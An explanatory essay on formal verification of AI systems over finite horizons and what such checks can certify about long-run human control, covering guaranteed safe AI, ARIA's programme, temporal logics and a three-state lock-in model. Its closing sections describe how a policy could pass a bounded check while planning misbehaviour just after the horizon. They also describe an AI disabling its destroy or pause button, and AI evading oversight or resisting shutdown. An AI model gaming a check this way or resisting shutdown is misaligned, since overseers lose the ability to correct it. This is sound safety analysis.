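# Finite-horizon verification and long-run human control over AI

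## World models, bounded checks and loss of human control

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and flight controllers, where testing alone is not reliable enough. Some AI researchers have recently argued for extending it to AI systems that act in the world. Before switching a system on, a developer would have to show that the probability of some unacceptable outcome stays below an agreed limit. One outcome that worries these researchers is humans losing control over AI systems.

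Many verification methods follow a system for only a fixed number of steps, the horizon T, but people want to keep control of AI indefinitely. A system can pass the check even if people lose control after step T or are already losing it at step T. Anyone who uses such a check to support a claim about long-run control therefore needs to know exactly what it covered.

### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe system

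In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that share three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change the world. The safety specification states formally which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The AI system itself can remain a black box.

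An appendix to the paper gives each part a mathematical type. The AI system is a policy, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The choice of range depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the paper says should ideally be decided by collective deliberation.

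A rollout is one simulated run of the policy inside the world model. The policy receives an observation and picks an action, the world model supplies the next state, and the cycle repeats T times. The trace is the sequence of facts true at each step. A rollout shows only one possible future, but the verifier must make a claim about all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. They want level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee, which requires at least knowing how much of the space of possibilities the verifier has not yet covered.

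The most demanding clause of the paper's definition concerns the world model, which should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much. For a system that screens DNA orders, one of the paper's examples, this means modelling how molecular structures relate to disease. That is hard, but the subject is bounded. A model for human control must include the people who supervise the AI systems, those who could switch them off, and those who may decide over several years that supervision is no longer worthwhile.

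The paper expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. It proposes instead to give the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to prove the specification for all of them. This helps, but choosing the set then becomes the hard part. Hardly any system will pass if the set includes handing every decision over to the AI system, but if the set excludes that behaviour, the check ignores one of the main ways in which humans could lose control.

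A sceptic may object that the world is too complex to model well enough for such a guarantee. The paper answers that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, and that every other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones. It also argues that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. This last argument has some force where an AI system seizes control by planning. It is much weaker where people gradually lose control through thousands of ordinary decisions to delegate, because that can happen without any AI system predicting the course of society.

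The clause covers only effects relevant *to the specification*, so the world model need not extend further into the future than the specification does. If the specification reads "no loss of control within twelve months", a world model that ends after a year satisfies the clause, even though it does not cover a loss of control in month thirteen.

### Where finite time enters

Nothing in the definition of guaranteed safe AI sets a horizon. A horizon comes in with the particular thing that someone proves. The clearest general statement of what that might be comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues this approach. In the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the properties of interest as typically having this form:

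$$\forall \theta \in \Theta:\quad P\big(B(x(t_1(\theta)),\theta)\;\big|\;A(x(t_0(\theta)),\theta)\big) \in [\,l(\theta),\,u(\theta)\,]$$

Here x is the path of the system through its possible states, and θ ranges over the circumstances the proof must cover. If condition A holds at time t₀, the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies between l and u. For example, A could be "humans can shut the system down on 1 January", B could be "humans cannot shut it down on 31 December", and u could be 0.001. If the world model is right, a valid certificate then limits the risk that humans cannot shut the system down on 31 December to one in a thousand.

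B describes the state at a single moment, so its value on 31 December doesn't reflect a loss of control in March that people had repaired by October, unless the modeller adds a variable that records it. The certificate also gives no bound for the following January. In principle, a proof of this form could cover every future date at once, because t₁ depends on θ. The thesis lists induction proofs among the usable certificates, and those need no last step. But proving something for every date takes a different kind of argument from following the system forward for T steps.

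Long horizons are also part of the case for using world models. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing gives poor assurance over long periods because the inputs a system meets will drift away from the test inputs, and because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Yet they also suggest that operators could shorten the horizon by running a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes the check again. Even their simplest illustration of world-model error, a small chance per step that the model is wrong, assumes a finite number of steps.

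### ARIA's programme since 2024

The ambition of the first thesis went well beyond any single application. Its central proposal was a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that AI systems and human experts would build together. The gatekeeper would let an autonomous AI system take on a task only with a proof that the risk was within bounds. Dalrymple hoped that a convincing demonstration, for instance in balancing an electricity grid, would create a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible. Rival developers and states would then have a reason to agree to use frontier AI only in that way. His rough conditions were that the path take under 15 years and that more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI be available along the way.

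In May 2026 the programme's second thesis appeared under the original title. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, Nora Ammann reports two changes in circumstances. Frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected in 2024, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved £18m from fine-tuning machine-learning models to verification tooling. That is a little under a third of the £59m total given on ARIA's launch page, *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had also become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient. Its applications begin with cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027. Ammann is now the programme's director and Dalrymple has become technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

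The second change matters more for human control than the money does. A gatekeeper constrains only the AI systems that people put behind it. Without an agreement, other systems run unchecked in the same world, and a world model that meets the clause about all relevant effects has to include them too.

The programme is also not a project to certify long-run human control. Dalrymple wanted early applications to be scientifically well understood and predictable in principle, and human control over decades is neither. Ammann's long list of possible applications, which runs from cryptographic libraries to weather prediction, does not include it. She does raise the concern in her thesis, but as an open question for social science about whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels people use to keep those institutions broadly aligned with their interests.

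### Loss of control, disempowerment and lock-in

Humans have lost control when they can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems concerned. Official definitions differ on whether control must also be hard or impossible to regain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the wording "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. The newer wording suits a world model better because a modeller can write down cost and possibility as features of the world, whereas whether a path is clear depends on what people know. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed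 Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not they could regain it.

The 2026 report also separates active from passive loss. In an active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, such as by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive kind, in which competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, the decisions grow too complex or opaque to follow, and oversight becomes impractical. The safety report's chapter on loss of control deals only with the active kind, so a specification modelled on it could miss passive loss altogether. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control through disruption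 alone, without any AI system gaining it. If so, a specification should describe what humans can still do, because verifying that no AI system is in charge would not show that humans have kept control.

Disempowerment is a sudden or gradual decline in human influence over outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines a gradual version in which AI spreads through the economy, displaces workers and leaves people unable to pay for basic needs. There is little evidence for such slow processes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that many small losses of individual autonomy might accumulate until they cross a threshold for society as a whole, but it calls this highly speculative and notes that methods for measuring it are lacking.

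Lock-in is a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer reverse. Disempowerment may or may not lead to lock-in. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It uses "locked-in indefinitely" for the impossible cases, which on its account need not involve extinction.

If the loss of human control is permanent, a verifier can learn whether it happened at any point in the first T steps by checking only step T, because control lost at step 5, for example, is still lost at step T. The probability that the loss has happened can therefore never decrease as T grows. A check made after the loss cannot reverse it, so the assurance has to come before.

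When loss of control is reversible, the state at step T may look healthy even though humans lost control earlier, so the verifier has to examine every step. Someone must also decide how long and how frequent tolerable lapses can be. If humans have not regained control by step T, the run doesn't show whether they would have done so later. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, makes this point precise.

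A modeller also has to assign a probability to humans regaining control. If recovery is "impossible", the probability is zero; if it is "extremely costly", the probability is perhaps one in 10,000 each month. Over a year the two models are nearly indistinguishable, since the second produces a recovery in about 0.12% of runs. But in the second model humans eventually regain control, after about 830 years on average, whereas in the first they never do.

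### A three-state example

A world model with only three states is enough to show most of the difficulties. The world is in one of these states each month. In Control, humans can direct, correct and stop the AI systems. In Dependence, they have handed over too much to do this, but they can still regain the ability. In Lock-in, they can never regain it. The table gives the probability of each transition from one month to the next.

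| This month | Next month: Control | Next month: Dependence | Next month: Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dependence | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Lock-in | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are invented and are not estimates of anything in the real world. They already include the AI systems' behaviour, so a different policy would require a different table.

A spell of Control lasts 50 months on average and a spell of Dependence about nine. Ten out of eleven spells of Dependence end with a return to Control. Dependence counts as loss of control under the European definition, but probably not under the 2026 safety report's definition, since recovery is fairly easy.

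Suppose a specification requires that the probability of reaching Lock-in from Control within three months not exceed 0.001. One rollout might be Control, Control, Dependence, Dependence, which has a probability of about 0.017. It contains no Lock-in, but that is very little evidence about whether the specification is met. Even 1,000 random rollouts would contain no Lock-in about 56% of the time.

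The verifier instead adds up the probabilities of all the routes to Lock-in. The world cannot reach Lock-in in the first month, because it must pass through Dependence first. By the second month, the probability of Lock-in is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The probability of being in Dependence is then 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.89 = 0.0374, and one hundredth of this moves to Lock-in in the third month, bringing the total to 0.000574. That is below 0.001, so the system passes. In the same third month, the probability of being in Dependence is about 0.053, more than ninety times the probability of Lock-in.

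## Writing long-run human control as a formal property

Long-run human control has no end date, unlike the three-month limit on Lock-in, so specifying it requires a notation for claims about all future times, such as temporal logic. Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for reasoning about programs that keep running. LTL describes infinite traces because the aim was to model computations of any length, as Tabajara and Vardi (2021) explain in *Linear Temporal Logic*.

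An LTL formula combines atoms, which are facts that are true or false at each step, with operators for time. G p means that p is true now and at every later step. F p means that p is true now or at some later step. X p means that p is true at the next step, and p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p holds until then. A model satisfies a formula if every run of the model does.

### Four candidate formulas

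Let *control* be true in any month when humans have control over the AI systems, and let *lost* be true in every other month. Let *decide* be true in any month when humans make the important decisions themselves. In the three-state example, *control* and *decide* are true in the Control state, and *lost* is true in the Dependence and Lock-in states, following the European definition of loss of control.

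The strictest candidate is G ¬lost, which requires that humans never lose control, even for a month. Many people would find this too strict, because a month of Dependence that people soon repair violates it just as Lock-in does.

The formula GF decide means that at every step, humans decide either then or at some later step. They therefore keep deciding forever, but there is no limit on how long they may lapse between decisions. The formula would still hold if humans made one decision per century and AI systems made all the others.

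The other two candidates concern what could happen as well as what does happen. Branching-time logic adds two quantifiers over runs, A for "on every run from here" and E for "on some run from here". AG EF control then means that from every reachable state, some run leads back to control. Alternating-time logic treats the future as a game in which humans and AI systems each choose an action at every step. ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F control is true in a state if humans have a strategy that restores control whatever the AI systems do. AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F control requires humans to have such a strategy in every reachable state.

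All four formulas are false in the three-state example because the world can go from Control to Dependence to Lock-in and stay there. Their differences appear in a milder model, where the 0.01 probability of moving from Dependence to Lock-in is added to the probability of staying in Dependence.

| Requirement | Formula | Verdict in the milder model |
|---|---|---|
| Humans never lose control | G ¬lost | False: the world can enter Dependence |
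| Humans decide again and again | GF decide | False: one possible run stays in Dependence for ever |
| Humans can always restore control, whatever the AI systems do | AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F control | Depends on who brings about the return to Control |
| A path back to control always exists | AG EF control | True |

If *decide* and *control* are true in the same months, each requirement in the table implies the ones below it. If every run returns to control, any human strategy works, and if humans have a strategy that works, there is a path back to control.

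These verdicts cover every possible run, however unlikely. In the milder model, the run that stays in Dependence forever has probability zero, so GF decide holds with probability one even though it does not hold on every run. More generally, in any finite model where fixed probabilities alone determine the next state, GF control has probability one if and only if AG EF control is true. This equivalence can fail once the model contains choices, because a path back may exist that nobody ever takes.

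### Which formula captures lock-in

AG EF control rules out lock-in without needing a label for locked-in states. A state counts as locked in if no path from it reaches control, and the verifier can find such states from the transitions alone. The more obvious formula, G ¬lock-in, needs a separate lock-in atom, and whoever assigns it must already know which states have no way back. Those states are easy to find in the transition table of a three-state model, but in a model with millions of states, finding them is a large part of the verifier's job.

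Lock-in depends on what those living under it can reverse, which favours the strategic formula, ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F control. Suppose the 0.10 monthly chance of leaving Dependence exists only because the AI systems sometimes hand back the access they hold. The milder model still satisfies AG EF control, because a path to Control exists. But humans cannot bring about the return themselves and would be stuck if the AI systems stopped cooperating. This is already lock-in by the definition, and ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F control is correctly false in Dependence. AG EF control is still a useful minimum, because a model that fails it contains states from which not even luck or the AI systems' cooperation could restore control.

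The strategic formula needs a more detailed model that specifies who can do what at each step. Its usual semantics also assumes that the players see the complete state of the world, and counts a strategy as available even if nobody would ever find it. The formula could therefore be true even if people do not know how to regain control. The basic logic has no probabilities, so a strategy that works nine times out of ten does not count. Probabilistic versions require only that the strategy succeed with at least a stated probability.

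No single rollout can show that recovery is impossible. A rollout that enters Dependence and stays there for twelve more months could come from the three-state example, where this happens in about 25% of spells, or from a rival model where nobody ever leaves Dependence. The trace is the same in both, so we cannot tell from it which model is right. Even an infinite run that never leaves Dependence is possible in both. If a rollout ends in the state Lock-in, the information that recovery is impossible comes from the modeller's label for that state.

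De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, make the general point while discussing planning: linear-time logics can describe the runs that happen, but not the ones that are merely possible. No LTL formula can therefore express AG EF control. If one did, every run of the milder model would satisfy it, because that model satisfies AG EF control. Deleting the transition from Dependence back to Control adds no new runs, so the remaining runs would still satisfy the formula, even though AG EF control would now be false. Deleting behaviour can thus destroy recoverability without violating any LTL formula that the original model satisfied, which matters when a verifier works on a simplified model.

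Rollouts are better at showing that recovery *is* possible. One rollout that goes from Dependence back to Control proves that recovery is possible from every state along the way. But AG EF control requires this for every reachable state, including those that no sampled run visited.

### The last step of a finite trace

Unlike the runs that LTL describes, a rollout has a last step. LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL but reads it over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi define when a trace π with last position n satisfies a formula at position i, written π, i ⊨ φ. For the temporal operators their definition amounts to this:

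$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi,i \models \mathsf{X}\varphi &\iff i<n \text{ and } \pi,i+1\models\varphi\\
\pi,i \models \mathsf{F}\varphi &\iff \pi,j\models\varphi \text{ for some } j \text{ with } i\le j\le n\\
\pi,i \models \mathsf{G}\varphi &\iff \pi,j\models\varphi \text{ for all } j \text{ with } i\le j\le n\\
\pi,i \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi &\iff \pi,j\models\psi \text{ for some } j \text{ with } i\le j\le n,\\
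&\qquad\ \text{ and } \pi,k\models\varphi \text{ for all } k \text{ with } i\le k<j
\end{aligned}
$$

The only difference from LTL is the upper limit n, but it changes the meaning of GF p. On a finite trace, GF p means only that p is true at the last position. GF p requires that for every position i there is a position j, no earlier than i, where p is true. When i is the last position, the only possible j is i itself, so p must be true there. Conversely, if p is true at the last position, that position serves as j for every i.

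On a finite trace, FG p requires a position from which p stays true until the end. If such a position exists, p is true at the last step. Conversely, if p is true at the last step, that step is such a position. FG p is therefore equivalent to GF p, which also holds exactly when p is true at the last step. On infinite traces the two differ, because GF control allows control to be lost and regained forever, while FG control requires it to become permanent.

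A finite run can thus pass just because its last state is Control. A twelve-month rollout that starts in Control, spends eleven months in Dependence and returns to Control in the last month satisfies both GF control and FG control, while one that stays in Control for eleven months and enters Dependence in the twelfth satisfies neither. In the three-state example, about 87% of twelve-month runs end in Control and would pass, including roughly 8% that lost control along the way. Over infinite runs, the probability of GF control is zero because a spell of Dependence eventually ends in Lock-in.

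Not every formula degenerates like this. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that, on a finite trace, G(stop → F stopped) still requires every stop order to take effect before the trace ends. Finite traces also have advantages. Software can minimise automata that read them much more easily than automata that read infinite traces, which makes it more practical to construct a controller automatically from its specification. Many tasks in robotics and planning also end, as Tabajara and Vardi note, but keeping human control is an ongoing task.

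### Safety, liveness and traces of every length

People often confuse requiring traces to be finite with bounding their length. LTLf allows finite traces of any length, so a proof over all finite traces of a model covers any number of steps, while a bounded check covers only the first T. How much this difference matters depends on the kind of property.

In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally distinguished safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction precise in 1985, and *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025) restates their definitions. A property is a safety property if every violation has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every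 finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. G ¬lost is a safety property because once control is lost in any month, no later month can undo the violation. GF decide is a liveness property because, after any finite trace, humans might still start deciding again the next month.

If a verifier proves G ¬lost for all finite traces of a model, then no infinite run of the model violates it either, because any violation would begin with a bad prefix, which is one of the finite traces already covered. A proof that covers only traces of up to T steps doesn't rule out later violations, because the shortest bad prefix might have T + 1 steps. In the three-state example, a check of G ¬lock-in passes at T = 1 and fails at T = 2. Covering every length usually takes an invariant or a similar argument.

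Liveness properties do not carry over in this way, and finite traces can make them either too lenient or too strict. If the verifier checks only traces of exactly T steps, GF decide means only that humans decide at step T, which is too lenient. If it checks traces of every length, the formula is too strict, because every month is the last month of some trace and humans must therefore decide in every month. Geatti and colleagues prove that checking GF p on such a model is the same as checking G p. A developer who wanted to test whether humans decide again and again would instead be testing whether they always decide, and a single month of delegation would fail the test.

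For F p, the result depends on whether the tool counts the empty trace. If it does, F p fails in every model, because the empty trace has no step at which p could be true. If it does not, the shortest trace has one step, so F p holds exactly when p is true at the start. A report that "humans eventually regain control" could then mean only that they had control to begin with. FG p also fails in every model if the empty trace counts, and is otherwise equivalent to G p.

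These results rest on a characterisation by Geatti and colleagues, who show that the safety properties on finite traces are those closed under prefixes. This means that if a trace satisfies the property, so does every opening stretch of it. A formula can therefore belong to different classes on finite and infinite traces. For example, G(stop → X stopped), which requires every stop order to take effect the following month, is a safety property on infinite traces. It is not one on finite traces, because a trace that ends with a stop order violates it, even though the same trace extended by one month could satisfy it. Replacing X with the *weak next* operator, which requires a formula to hold at the next step only if there is one, makes it a safety property again.

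The change can also go in the other direction. One example is the requirement that, at every step, the stop button works and keeps working until a review takes place or the trace ends. On finite traces, this only requires the button to work at every step, which is a safety property. On infinite traces, which never end, the same formula also requires infinitely many reviews, so it is no longer a safety property.

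The definition of liveness counts every conceivable continuation, even those the world model rules out. When a run of the three-state example enters Lock-in, anyone who knows the model knows that humans will never decide again. The trace alone does not rule out a return to human control, because one could still write "Control" as the next entry. Geatti and colleagues mention, as future work, relative versions of safety and liveness that take the environment into account. For human control, relative liveness amounts to recoverability, because a model satisfies AG EF control if and only if every finite run can continue, within the model, in a way that makes GF control true.

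### Inconclusive verdicts and LTLf+

Much of this trouble comes from requiring a yes-or-no verdict on an unfinished run. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, who work on runtime monitoring of programs, proposed a semantics for LTL with a third verdict. An unfinished run gets the verdict "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

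Under this semantics, GF decide and G(stop → F stopped) are inconclusive after every finite run. G ¬lock-in can come out false but never true. In the three-state example, 0.9% of twelve-month runs get "false" for this property and the other 99.1% get "inconclusive". These verdicts are accurate but provide very little assurance, because a monitor can report that humans have lost control but never that they will keep it.

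LTLf+ uses finite traces to describe infinite ones. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues put one of four quantifiers in front of an LTLf formula. Depending on the quantifier, the formula must hold on every opening stretch of an infinite trace, on at least one, on infinitely many, or on all but finitely many. GF decide then means that infinitely many opening stretches end in a month when humans decide, which restores the meaning it loses in plain LTLf. FG decide means that all but finitely many do.

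LTLf+ can express the same properties as LTL, and it lets software use the more convenient automata for finite traces. In the worst case, however, checking a model against an LTLf+ formula takes memory exponential in the formula's length, whereas LTL needs only polynomial memory. Aminof and colleagues expect LTLf+ to perform much better in practice, and their related logic PPLTL+, whose operators refer to the past, avoids the exponential increase. LTLf+ does not make a bounded check any more informative, since no finite number of steps can establish that something happens infinitely often.

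Aminof and colleagues proved that every LTL formula has an equivalent in LTLf+ but gave no general translation. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) gives the first. It rewrites the formula into a normal form, which can make it exponentially longer, and then translates the normal form into LTLf+ in linear time. The final automaton can still be doubly exponential in the length of the original formula, as it can when built directly from LTL.

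Translating by hand is risky when the event that should recur takes several steps. For example, humans might issue a stop order that stays pending from the next month until it takes effect. If this happens once, within the first three months, every longer opening stretch also contains it. Under a naive translation, infinitely many stretches then satisfy the formula, although humans stopped the system only once. Weinhuber and colleagues avoid this by counting a stretch only if the event is first completed at its last step. They also warn against choosing the wrong next operator. With the strong next, GX p is false on every finite trace because the last step has no successor, and F combined with the weak next is true on every finite trace for the same reason.

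### Deadlines instead of "eventually"

A developer can also change the requirement itself. "Every stop order eventually takes effect" becomes "every stop order takes effect within k steps":

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{stop} \rightarrow (\mathit{stopped} \lor \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{stopped} \lor \dots \lor \mathsf{X}^k\,\mathit{stopped})\big)$$

Here Xᵏ stands for k consecutive "next" operators. On infinite traces this is a safety property, because k steps after an order we can tell whether the system has obeyed. A bounded check can therefore find violations, and a proof for finite traces of every length holds for infinite runs too. The deadline is also closer to what people want, since a stop order that takes effect after a century is of little use.

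Suppose the requirement is that humans regain control within k months of losing it. Someone has to choose k, and the choice can decide the result. In the three-state example, about 46% of spells of Dependence meet a six-month deadline, 68% a twelve-month deadline and 85% a two-year deadline. No deadline raises the figure above 91%, because the remaining spells end in Lock-in.

The end of the trace is also a problem here. With T = 12 and k = 3, the trace covers the full three months only for orders issued by month 9. If a later order is still pending in month 12, the ordinary next operator produces a violation and the weak next operator produces a pass, but neither result is evidence about what the system would have done.

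A more serious problem is that these formulas hold trivially if nobody ever issues a stop order. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies such cases in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. One example uses FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds a rule that if an event called "act" occurs, a "reset" must follow. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One triggers "act" and later performs the reset, while the other never triggers "act". Both satisfy the specification, but the rule comes into play only on the first. Bacchiani tests whether a successful run would still satisfy the specification if a reset were impossible. If it would, the rule made no difference on that run, and the paper measures how often this happens among successful runs.

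This is a central difficulty for human control, because in a passive loss of control people may stop giving orders. A world model in which everyone has become too dependent to press the stop button satisfies every formula about what must happen after a stop order, because no order is ever given. The verifier should therefore treat the stop order as an input that could arrive in any reachable state and check what follows, rather than rely on a prediction of when people will press the button.

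### Measuring human power

The formulas above separate possible from impossible but give no degrees in between. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does. It is roughly the number of different goals a person could reach. A goal is a set of states the person might want to bring about, and the AI system does not need to know which goals the person actually has. From a world model and a model of human behaviour, it estimates the probability V(s, g) that the person would reach goal g from state s if they pursued it. The person's power in state s is

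$$W(s)=\log_2 \sum_{g} V(s,g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

and its unit is the bit. Someone who can bring about any one of eight goals with certainty has three bits of power. The exponent ζ rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth nothing.

Heitzig and Potham intend the measure as an objective for AI systems, so they also combine it across people and over time. They choose the formula so that giving more power to someone who already has at least one bit cannot offset taking away another person's last binary choice. Future power counts too, discounted for each step of delay.

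The revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the measure from axioms. The capability to reach a goal is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the expected capability at the next step. If the goal is a return to Control and the discount factor is 0.99 per month, the capability is about 0.83 in Dependence and zero in Lock-in. If recovery has a chance of one in 10,000 each month, as in the earlier illustration of "extremely costly", the capability is about 0.01. AG EF control separates 0.01 from zero, but the gap between 0.83 and 0.01 is much larger and is probably the one that matters to people who have to live through the loss of control.

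However, the discount weakens the measure as a test of long-run control. Heitzig and Potham used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in their 2025 experiment. If a step is a month, everything after the first fifty years carries only 0.24% of the total weight. The 2026 theory also assumes a finite model without cycles, but the three-state example has cycles. To remove them, a modeller would have to give each month its own copy of the three states and stop at some last month, which reintroduces a finite horizon.

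Humans can also have high power by this measure and still be unable to stop the system. In the 2025 analysis, an AI system that maximises the measure would generally leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because once destroyed it could no longer help anyone. If it estimated that it greatly increased human power, it might disable the pause button as well. By the definition used here, humans would then have lost control. The empirical evidence is also thin. In all five training runs in a small gridworld, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the human's way. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate world model, particularly in its assumptions about human behaviour.

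A specification can use the measure without making it the AI system's objective. It could require that nobody's power ever falls below a chosen number of bits and that every stop order takes effect within k steps. Both are safety properties, so a single finite trace can refute either.

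## What a pass over a bounded horizon certifies

A verifier that covers every trace up to T steps proves something that no single trace can. Anyone who relies on a pass should be able to state what it proves, with all its conditions, in one sentence.

### The claim in full

A pass supports a claim of this form:

$$\text{for every } M\in\mathcal{M} \text{ and } s\in I:\quad P_{M,\pi,s}\big(\varphi \text{ is violated within } T \text{ steps}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

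Here 𝓜 is the set of world models, I the set of initial states, π the AI system's policy, φ the property, T the horizon and ε the probability limit. In the three-state example, suppose φ forbids Lock-in, T is 12 months and ε is 1%. The claim is then that, in this model, if the world starts in Control, the probability of Lock-in by month 12 is at most 1%.

To check it, let c, d and l be the probabilities of Control, Dependence and Lock-in. Each month they change as follows:

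$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{t+1}&=0.98\,c_t+0.10\,d_t\\
d_{t+1}&=0.02\,c_t+0.89\,d_t\\
l_{t+1}&=l_t+0.01\,d_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Starting from c = 1, twelve rounds give l = 0.0088, or 0.88%. The system passes.

The verdict depends on every part of the claim. If the world starts in Dependence, the probability of Lock-in by month 12 is 7.1%, and the system fails. Even a 2% chance that the world was already in Dependence at launch pushes the probability just over the limit, so someone has to establish that humans have control on the first day, which the verifier assumes. If the property forbids any loss of control, including Dependence, the probability of a violation is 21.5%. If the monthly chance of moving from Dependence to Lock-in is 0.012 instead of 0.010, the probability of Lock-in is about 1.05%, and nobody could measure a social process precisely enough to distinguish those two monthly rates.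 With T = 13, the probability is 1.01%, so a system that passes at twelve months fails when the horizon is one month longer.

A pass at month 12 puts no upper bound on the later risk of Lock-in. Suppose two models match the example up to month 12, but one makes Lock-in impossible from month 13 onwards and the other makes it certain in month 13. A twelve-month check returns 0.88% for both, so the pass is compatible with an eventual risk anywhere between 0.88% and 100%.

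### What the example does after month 12

If the transition table stays the same, we can carry on with the arithmetic.

| Time | Control | Dependence | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 87% | 12% | 0.88% |
| Year 10 | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Year 50 | 34% | 6% | 60% |

The probability of Lock-in tends to 1, because the world can always reach it from Control and can never leave it. Reaching Lock-in takes 650 months on average, or about 54 years.

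The first year is unusually safe because the world starts in Control. The second year adds 1.65 percentage points to the risk of Lock-in, nearly twice as much as the first. After that, a world that has avoided Lock-in faces a risk of about 1.85% a year. Compounding the first-year risk gives 8.5% by year 10 and 36% by year 50, roughly half the true values.

At month 12, the 12% of runs in Dependence don't count as violations, but each is about eight times as likely as a run in Control to reach Lock-in during the following year. A report on a bounded check should therefore give the distribution of states at T as well as the probability of a violation before T. This takes almost no extra work, because a verifier that calculates exactly, as above, already has the distribution, and one that uses rollouts can count how many end in each state.

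A developer can also include the state at T in the specification, for instance by requiring at most a 5% probability of Dependence at month 12. The example would fail this requirement. This only works if the world model has a variable for the condition. A model with only two states, "locked in" and "not locked in", would class 99% of runs as not locked in at month 12, but would not distinguish the eighth of those runs that were in Dependence.

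### Three ways harm falls outside the check

Some harm starts after T. A run can be in Control at month 12, enter Dependence in month 15 and reach Lock-in in month 20. Examining the first twelve months of that run, however closely, would not have revealed the problem. The original transition table may also be wrong by then, because other developers will have released new systems and institutions will have adapted to them.

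Other harm starts before T and finishes afterwards. In the example, just over half of the second year's Lock-ins come at the end of a spell of Dependence that was already under way at month 12. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control similarly, as many less severe disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A check could cover all of the weakening but end a month before the event. Reporting the state at T helps most in this case.

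The last possibility is that the developer chose the system because it passed, and that this selection favoured harm that comes later. Developers usually train many candidates and keep one that passes. Suppose a rival policy blocks both exits from Dependence, recovery and Lock-in, for twelve months, and then moves every dependent run to Lock-in in month 13. Its probability of Lock-in by month 12 is zero, against 0.88% for the original policy, so a developer who ranks candidates by the check will prefer it even though its probability of Lock-in by month 13 is 21.5%.

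In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of his plan, Dalrymple (writing as davidad) argued that model-checking could entirely rule out capable but misaligned behaviour, whether caused by deception or by a goal that generalised badly. He added that this holds relative to the formal specification. If the specification stops at month 12, a system that plans to misbehave in month 13 satisfies it, so the verifier correctly passes it.

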